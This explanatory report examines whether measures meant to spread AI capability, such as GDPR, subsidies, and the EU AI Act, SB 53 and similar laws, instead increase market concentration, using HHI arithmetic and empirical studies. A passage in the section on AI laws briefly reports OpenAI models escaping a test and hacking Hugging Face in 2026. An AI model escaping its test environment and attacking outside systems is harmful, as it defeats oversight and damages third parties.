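# When interventions meant to reduce AI concentration end up increasing it

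## What AI concentration is and when a remedy has made it worse

Concentration, in economics, is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or most of an input that the market depends on. In artificial intelligence (AI), the most important input is computing power, and a few American companies own a great deal of it. Governments and companies have tried to spread AI capability more widely. Governments have paid subsidies, given researchers computing time, passed laws on AI and examined mergers. Companies have given start-ups cloud credits and released models that anyone can download. Critics say many of these measures strengthened the largest firms instead.

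Whether the critics are right in a given case depends on which part of the industry they mean and what would have happened without the remedy.

### The layers of the industry

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers. Chip companies design the processors. Cloud companies install them in data centers and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Developers use compute to train and run general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Other firms, and often the developers themselves, turn the models into applications such as coding assistants, search tools, and programs that answer customer complaints.

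Chips are the most concentrated layer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites one bank's estimate from February 2024 that the American company Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The estimate is nearly three years old. It also leaves out Google's AI chips, which are a different type of processor, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips was lower.

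Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing. In the third quarter of 2026 they received 26, 19 and 16 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, or 61 percent together, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses data from the research firm Synergy. No other company had more than 4 percent, though SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic had just entered the top ten. The data cover all kinds of cloud services, including many unrelated to AI.

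At the model layer, closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Open models therefore earn little of the revenue, but these figures don't show how concentrated the market is among closed developers. Closed models' revenue share could be 96 percent whether one company earned all of it or ten companies split it equally.

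Concentration is hardest to measure among applications, since a legal research tool and an image generator hardly compete with each other. The closest measure is an estimate of all spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, in which OpenAI's own products had 39 percent and Microsoft's, which run on OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent. That estimate is too old to describe today's market, and it combines models and applications. It also doesn't measure an advantage that the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, considers important. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software and search engines that people already use, while a start-up with an equally good product has to find its customers one by one.

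Concentration in one layer need not rise or fall with concentration in another. Korinek and Vipra reported that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, and described competition among developers as fierce. Meanwhile, Nvidia supplied chips to all the leading developers.

A measure can therefore spread out one layer while concentrating another. Suppose a government pays two hundred start-ups to train their own models. The model layer gains two hundred developers, but if nearly all of them rent their computing from the three hyperscalers, most of the money goes to those three, and their share of the cloud market may rise. The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose cheap and capable model unsettled investors in January 2025. Cheaper models lead to more use, and most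 of that use runs in the cloud. On the day Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day of share prices is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible enough that we can't usefully say whether concentration rose without specifying the layer.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Two economists arrived at it separately, as ProMarket (2024) recounts. Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study patterns of trade, and Orris Herfindahl applied the index to the American steel industry in a dissertation of 1950. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

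HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the number of firms falls or their sizes become more unequal, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Suppose a new rule costs more than the smallest firm can afford, and the firm closes. If its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent and the index rises to about 3,580. The size of the increase depends on this assumed split. The index would reach 3,800 if every customer went to the market leader, but only 3,400 if they all went to the third firm.

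The same arithmetic on the cloud shares for the third quarter of 2026 gives roughly 1,360, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 1,293. A year earlier, the same three companies had shares of 29, 20 and 13 percent and contributed 1,410. By this measure, the cloud market became somewhat less concentrated over the year, mainly because Amazon lost share.

All of this depends on how the market is defined, and a company can make itself look small by defining it broadly. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who told Congress in 2020 that the company accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion global market. Its share of online retail alone would be much larger. The cloud figure of 1,360 has the same weakness because it covers the whole world and every kind of workload. A start-up that needs thousands of the newest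 AI chips in one country next month has far fewer sellers to choose from.

### What counts as a backfire

A backfire is an outcome in which a measure leaves concentration higher than it would have been without the measure. The comparison is with a world that nobody observed, which economists call the counterfactual. Three questions decide whether a case qualifies and what kind of case it is:

1. Was spreading capability an aim of the measure, or did it have another purpose, such as privacy or local jobs?
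2. Did concentration rise, and at which layer?
3. Would it have risen anyway?

How to judge a policy that increases concentration depends on the policy's purpose. Legislators may decide that a privacy law is worth having even if it leaves a market more concentrated, but a program of computing grants meant to reduce concentration has failed if it has that effect.

The hardest part is estimating how concentrated AI would have become without the remedy, because strong forces were already concentrating it. A frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, costs a lot to train but comparatively little to run for one more customer, so the developer with the most customers can spread the training cost over more of them. That cost has also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used in frontier models grew about fourfold a year over fifteen years, and spending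 on it about threefold a year.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if customers will pay developers $10 billion a year above running costs and staying at the frontier costs $1 billion a year, the market can support ten developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $3 billion, it can support three. Korinek and Vipra call this a "growing force towards natural monopoly", but they add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether the market or the cost will grow faster. If customers' payments above running costs also triple, the market can support ten developers again.

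Funding and hiring both push the industry toward concentration. Large technology companies have financed many of the leading laboratories, and researchers prefer employers who offer plenty of compute. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) concluded that the commercial AI industry already seemed likely to become less competitive unless policymakers stepped in. Since many people expected concentration to rise anyway, a rise after a subsidy or a law doesn't by itself show that the intervention caused it.

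The underlying trend in concentration is also too unsteady to subtract from the change that follows a remedy. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, one model had a clear technical lead; fourteen months later they described a crowded field. In cloud computing, the three largest providers held 61 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent the year after that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 their share was back to 61 percent. If a law had taken effect in late 2023, a critic writing in 2025 could have blamed it for a two-point rise, and a defender writing in 2026 could have pointed out that the share hadn't changed, but neither comparison would have shown what the law did.

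A better test compares the market with a similar one that the measure did not affect. Suppose the HHI rises from 3,000 to 3,200 where the measure applies and from 3,000 to 3,150 where it doesn't. The best estimate of the backfire is then 50 points, a quarter of what a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The method can also show a backfire where concentration fell, if it fell further in the unaffected market. In AI, an unaffected market is hard to find because the same few companies sell nearly everywhere and change their products for the whole world at once.

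Two other disappointing outcomes are often mistaken for backfires. One is failure, as when a grant program reaches too few start-ups to matter. The taxpayer loses money, but the market is no more concentrated than it would have been. The other is enrichment, where firms receive money but their market shares stay the same. If a tax break pays every firm in proportion to its sales, the leader in the four-firm example collects 40 percent of the money and still has 40 percent of the market. Growth in a company's revenue is poor evidence of concentration for the same reason. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its market share fell by three points because the market as a whole grew by 55 percent. An incumbent, a firm that already holds a strong position, may use extra money to buy market share later. That would be a delayed backfire, but showing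 that it happened requires separate evidence.

### The economic ideas behind the worry

Economists suspected that public measures favor incumbents long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new rivals who take a share of it, unless the industry can keep the number of recipients small. An eligibility threshold, such as a minimum investment, can limit the recipients in this way.

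Stigler's rule is too sweeping. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and cites that famous line as the main example. The article itself contains evidence against the rule. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, which doesn't depend on industry capturing its regulators. Rules can do real good and still favor large firms, which can bear fixed costs more easily. Peltzman's examples are drug approval, which small innovators can hardly afford, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which drove out many small banks.

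Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm profits from a burden on every firm if the burden raises the price it can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises its own average cost. Suppose a rule costs every firm $1 million a year in staff, audits and legal advice. That is 10 cents a unit for a company that sells ten million units a year and $2 a unit for one that sells half a million. If some of the small companies give up and the price rises by 50 cents, the large one earns 40 cents more on every unit it was already selling. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require the large firm to lose money first. The large firm gains just as much when the people who wrote the rule didn't intend to help it, which makes the idea more useful than regulatory capture for judging well-meant measures.

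Korinek and Vipra brought these concerns to AI. Besides the rising cost of training, they worry about mergers and exclusive contracts that join developers to the owners of chips, clouds and data. They expect concentration in very advanced AI to give companies power well beyond the market. They think the European Union's AI Act may help small developers by forcing large ones to disclose more about their models, but may also hurt small developers by adding paperwork. This view is hard to test because it allows for either result. They are more critical of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the transfer of data between firms and so may add to the market power of those that already hold the most data.

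## Europe's privacy law and the market for web technology

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law whose effect on concentration economists have measured best. It was adopted in 2016 and took effect on May 25, 2018. Its main aim was to protect personal data. A firm needs a legal ground to process such data, which for a website is usually the visitor's consent, and it may collect only what it needs. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

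A secondary hope was that the law would help competition. It lets people move their data between firms, which should make it easier to leave a dominant service. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, point out that in 2012 the European Commission expected the future law to help competition.

Most of the evidence comes from web technology, which is easier to observe than most industries. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos and add social media sharing buttons. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers and often sends something that identifies the visitor. Researchers who record these contacts can see which vendors thousands of firms use, and when a firm drops one.

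### The week after the deadline

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the contacts on 27,303 websites. They started from the 2,000 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. A program opened each homepage through a connection that made it appear to be in France, once in the two days before the law took effect and thirteen more times by early December.

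The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 one week after it, a fall of 15 percent. Most of the fall came within a few days of the deadline.

Sites were much more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the market became more concentrated as it shrank. The HHI for all vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Both numbers are small on a scale that runs to 10,000, partly because the calculation puts every kind of vendor into a single market and counts each of Google's services as a separate vendor. Google's services together had 28.8 percent of all links between websites and vendors before the law and 31.9 percent a week later. Counted as one company, Google alone would contribute 829 points to the HHI before the law and 1,018 after.

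Facebook was the other company to gain share, though only from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6 percent. The preference for the leaders is clearest among sites that had used two competing vendors and dropped one. When one of the two was Google's advertising platform, sites kept it 98.9 percent of the time. They kept Google Analytics, which measures a site's audience, 93.5 percent of the time, and kept Facebook over other social media vendors 87.2 percent of the time.

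These gains were relative. Facebook was present on 49.8 percent of the sites before the law and 45 percent a week later, and Google's main services also lost sites.

Johnson and colleagues found little sign that consent requests favored large firms, as some economists had expected before the GDPR. The expectation was that visitors asked to approve a list of vendors might more readily accept names they knew, and that sites wanting their consent would drop the unknown ones. But the HHI rose by 25 points both among sites that used a known consent tool and among sites that didn't. Johnson and colleagues also cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none of which named its vendors on the first consent screen. Visitors who never saw the names could hardly have favored Google over a rival, so the researchers attribute the increase to choices made by the websites.

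It is less certain why the websites preferred large vendors. The large vendors may simply have had better products. They may also have looked legally safer. As Peukert and colleagues explain, a website can be jointly liable for what its vendor does with personal data, so it has reason to choose a vendor that can afford good lawyers. In 2018 Google and Facebook stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so sites had to send each of them a separate signal. Most sites kept them anyway, so convenience in handling consent can't be the explanation.

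Hardly any of the change came from vendors going out of business. The largest vendor to disappear from sites with mostly European visitors had served only 101 of those sites.

The study's weak point is that it has no control group. Foreign websites had to obey the law if they targeted Europeans, and some applied it to all their visitors, so the study could only compare the same sites before and after. Such comparisons are often worthless, but this one is much better than usual because the change was abrupt, came at a date fixed long in advance, and affected every category of vendor except those that sell help with privacy compliance. Sites with no European visitors also cut fewer vendors than sites with a few.

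### What remained by December

The 17 percent increase in overall HHI had disappeared by early December, when the average site used slightly more vendors than before the law. Critics who cite the increase often leave this out. Johnson and colleagues found a lasting increase in only one of the four largest categories.

| Market | HHI before the law | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
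|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Advertising was the category that regulators had watched most closely, and sites still used 6 percent fewer advertising vendors in December than in May.

Even if the effect lasted only a few months, it shows that websites cut small vendors when they had to cut quickly. But the study can't establish that the GDPR left web technology as a whole more concentrated in the long run. Even the 6.3 percent figure for advertising is less certain than the first-week figures, because it compares December with May rather than with a December without the law, and the market was also changing for other reasons. The number of vendors per site had grown by about 6 percent in the year before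 the law. Only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by December, and most of the recovery came from sites adding vendors they hadn't used before.

Johnson and colleagues cautiously suggest that the effect faded because websites relaxed their compliance when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators issued no fines over these practices until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In the same study, sites dropped vendors and concentration rose at two later moments when enforcement seemed closer: a revision of the industry's consent system in the fall of 2020 and a French compliance deadline in the spring of 2021. This is decent evidence that the first increase was not a coincidence. It also makes the recovery less reassuring, because concentration may have fallen partly due to the lack of enforcement.

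### Other websites and mobile apps

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites for a year before the law and six months after it, usually with two observations a month. The year of earlier data let them separate a sudden change from the existing trend, which Johnson and colleagues couldn't do with a single scan before the deadline. European sites with European audiences cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 7.6 percent. Sites outside Europe with audiences outside Europe, which the law didn't cover, cut theirs by 2.2 percent.

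They found a much smaller rise in concentration. When they counted each company once, the HHI rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent, a tenth of the relative increase in the other study. Nearly all of the rise came from Google, whose share grew by 0.27 percentage points from 29.7 percent. Google gained most in analytics, up 1.4 percentage points from 39.4 percent, and gained 0.4 percentage points in advertising. It lost 1.1 percentage points in video and audio players, where it started with three quarters of the market.

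The two results are compatible. Peukert and colleagues used records from servers in California, so they mostly saw what websites showed to Americans, and for 62 percent of their sites neither the owner nor the audience was in the EU. Their figure is best read as the law's spillover onto the rest of the web, while the 17 percent is its peak effect on what European visitors encountered. The nearest thing to a control group in either study is Peukert and colleagues' check of piracy websites, which have little reason to obey a privacy law and showed no significant change in their use of vendors.

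The largest estimated effects in this literature are for mobile apps, and they are harder to trust. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47 percent. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that consumers would benefit 32 percent less from apps in the long run. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs.

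A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) offered a simpler explanation for the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop, losing about a tenth of its apps in each of the periods before and after the law.

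This is a strong objection to the claim about exits but a weaker one to the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's cleanup of its own store can't explain. However, the decline in new apps began before the law took effect. The researchers think developers were anticipating the law, which is reasonable but hard to prove.

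The app study doesn't establish that the privacy law increased concentration. It counts apps and measures their use, but it doesn't report the market shares of the companies behind them. A store can lose a million apps that almost nobody uses without becoming noticeably more concentrated.

### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

When a rule favors large firms, the usual explanation is the fixed cost of compliance, which is the same for firms of any size. Suppose a law costs every firm $1 million. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $5 billion and 20 percent for a firm with sales of $5 million. If the smaller firm's profit margin was below 20 percent, it now makes a loss.

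The result depends heavily on the assumption that the whole cost is fixed. If F is the fixed cost, R the firm's revenue and v the part of the cost that grows in proportion to revenue, then

compliance cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

A larger firm usually has more products, staff and data to check, so v, the compliance cost that grows in proportion to revenue, is rarely zero. If v is 1 percent, the small firm pays 21 percent of its revenue and the large one pays 1.02 percent. The small firm's burden is still about 20 times the large firm's, compared with 1,000 times when v is zero. If the law exempts the small firm, the large one carries the heavier burden.

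Large companies appear to understand that fixed regulatory costs burden smaller rivals more. An analysis described in ProMarket of more than 20,000 lobbying reports that mentioned specific regulatory costs found that larger firms were significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules with fixed costs.

Fixed costs explain at most part of the GDPR results. They may account for some of the missing apps, since developers complained of paying for legal advice and data protection officers. But the web vendors mostly stayed in business, and they lost customers who thought a bigger supplier was safer. An exemption from paperwork wouldn't have helped them much, because their customers would still have feared liability.

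Researchers disagree about how compliance costs vary with firm size across the economy. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to extract American agencies' own cost estimates from federal rules issued between 1970 and 2018. The average small firm faced costs of $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for the average large firm. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5 percent at small firms and rose by 1.4 percent at large ones, compared with others in the same state, industry and year. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend caused the results. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* similarly associates 10 percent more regulatory restrictions on an industry with about 0.5 percent fewer small firms, and with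 no similar change among large ones.

Singla also estimates that rising regulatory costs explain 31 to 37 percent of the increase in market power in the United States. This is a much bolder claim, because it multiplies the effect of particular cost increases by the growth in costs over the whole period. The costs measured are also unlike those of a privacy law. They exclude financial and antitrust rules, and the largest part comes from environmental rules, which often require new equipment.

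In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured how much firms spend on complying with regulation. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance.

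Firms with around 500 employees had the heaviest burden. The share of their wage bill they spent on compliance was about 47 percent higher than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent higher than the largest firms'. By these figures, the largest firms' share was about 25 percent higher than the smallest firms', the reverse of what the fixed-cost example predicts. Trebbi and colleagues explain the rise up to 500 employees mainly by exemptions, since many American rules apply only above a certain size. Beyond that point, firms can hand the work to specialists and spread the cost over more staff. The researchers found no evidence that differences in agencies' enforcement played a part.

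The disagreement with Singla comes partly from what each study counts. Singla's figures are agencies' estimates of what rules will cost, including equipment. The main figures from Trebbi and colleagues are wages paid, and they include small firms that are exempt. Those figures leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and the cost of outside lawyers and accountants. They also cover only existing firms, not founders who looked at the rules and gave up, so the study probably understates the obstacle for newcomers.

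Even so, the heavy burden on mid-sized firms matters for concentration, because a company with 500 employees is more likely to threaten a market leader than one with five. In the earlier example of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI rose from 3,000 to about 3,580 when the smallest firm closed. If the rule spares that firm but the one with 20 percent closes, and its customers divide up in the same way, the index rises to about 4,060. Several AI laws exempt small firms. Such an exemption can protect the weakest competitors and still leave the market more concentrated if the threshold falls just below the firms that were catching up with the leader.

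## AI laws that fall on developers by size

Four laws now regulate the most capable AI models based on the size of the model or its developer: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Legislators wrote them mainly to prevent harm, so any increase in concentration would be a side effect. Critics have predicted such an increase, arguing that only the largest developers can afford the paperwork. Defenders reply that the laws require this paperwork only from the largest developers.

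No published study appears to have measured how any of these laws affects concentration, and it is too early to expect one. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, California's has applied for eleven months, and the EU has postponed the duties that matter most to small firms. For now we can only consider whom each law burdens and whether that burden is likely to help the leading developers.

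### Who has to comply

All four laws measure a model by its training compute, counted in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training.

The other two states modeled their laws on California's, which creates two tiers of developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

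Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up that adapts another company's frontier model seems to fall outside both tiers, because the definition requires the firm itself to use that much computing power.

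MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill applied to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That version replaced the original test with California's revenue line. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Illinois copied the same thresholds and added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

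The AI Act's strictest rules on models apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the developer can contest this by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Fines for these developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, apply to firms of any size.

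| Law | Who has the heaviest duties for models | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 |
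| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $17 million, and a run at the 10²⁶ threshold costs about $174 million. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller run, so it may be subject to the AI Act's full duties for its model while being exempt from all three American laws.

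### The capture argument

According to the capture argument, frightened legislators who know little about AI turn to the leading developers for help, and the developers steer them toward rules that newcomers can't meet. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, calls these rules "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats" in the Washington Examiner article *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. He credits Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, with the point that incumbents often write the rules themselves.

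The argument spread after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the U.S. Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Later that year the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused some large companies of stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models.

Investors in start-ups make a version of this argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The venture capital firm a16z, which speaks for what it calls "Little Tech" (start-ups and open-source developers), argues that bills like those in California and New York impose complex procedures even on small developers with no ties to those states. Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, warns that fifty different state regimes would burden start-ups disproportionately.

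IBM and Meta, both large companies, also opposed the RAISE Act on the ground that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, answered that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

The history of SB 53 fits the theory of capture poorly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators satisfied opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits, removing models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Even Laye says that those lobbying for lighter rules were always the largest firms.

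The higher revenue threshold frees developers with sales between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties, and these mid-sized firms are the most likely to threaten a leader. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have kept the audits and lowered the threshold, so that a challenger with $150 million in sales had to pay for them too.

OpenAI's behavior since then is harder to interpret. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company might change its mind because of that gap, without any plan to burden competitors.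 And as long as the law exempts most of OpenAI's smaller rivals, making it stricter burdens OpenAI more than it burdens them.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces new state recommendations, including baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. If legislators applied both to every developer regardless of size, the law, which now has almost no direct cost for start-ups, would impose a large fixed cost on them. The capture argument would then be much stronger, whoever had lobbied for the change.

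### Costs that reach smaller firms indirectly

The defenders are right that the direct cost of the three state laws, as they stand, falls on incumbents. In SB 53, the California legislature stated its aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the cost is too small to weaken an incumbent. If compliance takes fifty people at $400,000 each, it costs $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. The additional cost is even lower because, as the legislature noted, the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily.

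A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue has to start its compliance work from nothing. If it needed the same fifty people, they would cost 4 percent of its revenue. A firm with slightly lower revenue would pay almost none of this. Such a jump in cost can discourage growth or make selling to an incumbent more attractive, though I doubt it matters much here.

The firm would have fewer models to assess and could copy the frameworks its larger rivals have to publish. Anyone training above 10²⁶ operations already spends far more on compute.

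AI laws are more likely to affect small firms through contracts. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the new disclosures, audits and incident deadlines will change vendor contracts and the checks that businesses make before buying. A bank that gets used to receiving independent audit reports from the largest developers may start asking every AI supplier for one. A start-up that the law doesn't require to have an audit would then have to pay for one or lose the sale. Something similar happened under Europe's privacy law, when websites dropped small vendors that had done nothing wrong. The same effect from AI laws is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

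Liability gives customers less reason to avoid small suppliers than it did under the privacy law, when websites feared sharing the blame for a vendor's mistakes. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers, so a customer takes on no new legal risk under that law by choosing a small one. The AI Act's high-risk rules are closer to the privacy law. They give deployers, the firms that put AI systems to use, duties of their own, and a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties. A hospital using a high-risk system therefore has some reason to prefer a supplier with a large legal department.

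Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The second description is better here because the thresholds are the same, so a start-up below 10²⁶ operations is exempt in all three states. Similar bills are pending elsewhere, and CSIS sees signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

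The complaint about a patchwork is stronger against a different group of laws. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Colorado, Illinois and California also have rules on discrimination and automated decisions, which depend on how people use a system, not on how much compute went into it. A ten-person company selling hiring software in several states may have to follow several of these rules, but the resulting costs don't come from SB 53 or the two laws modeled on it.

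### What a compute threshold misses

Legislators chose training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. But compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk", as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 also counts those operations toward its 10²⁶ threshold,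 so the models still fall below it.

Anthropic itself is probably still covered by SB 53. One commenter in the same discussion thought its strongest models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law's main duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. For a model below that threshold, the law doesn't require a safety framework or a release report, and it only encourages developers to report incidents.

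A compute threshold also affects competition by favoring efficient developers. If a leader needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a given level of capability and a rival with weaker methods needs twice as many, the rival's model crosses the American threshold and the leader's doesn't, although the two are equally dangerous. If the rival's revenue is below $500 million, it has to do little more than file a short report. If its revenue is above that, it has to assess its model for catastrophic risks, which the leader doesn't have to do.

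Small firms can benefit from the same gap through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. This can reproduce much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version doesn't.

Thresholds also cover too many models as compute gets cheaper. When the Biden administration first used the figure of 10²⁶ in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, according to Maldonado, who cites a projection of about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will reach Europe's lower threshold by the end of 2028. These figures are for models, not companies, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that forecasts based on rising compute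 may be too high. Still, the expected increase matters for entrants in Europe, where no revenue test protects a small developer whose model crosses the threshold.

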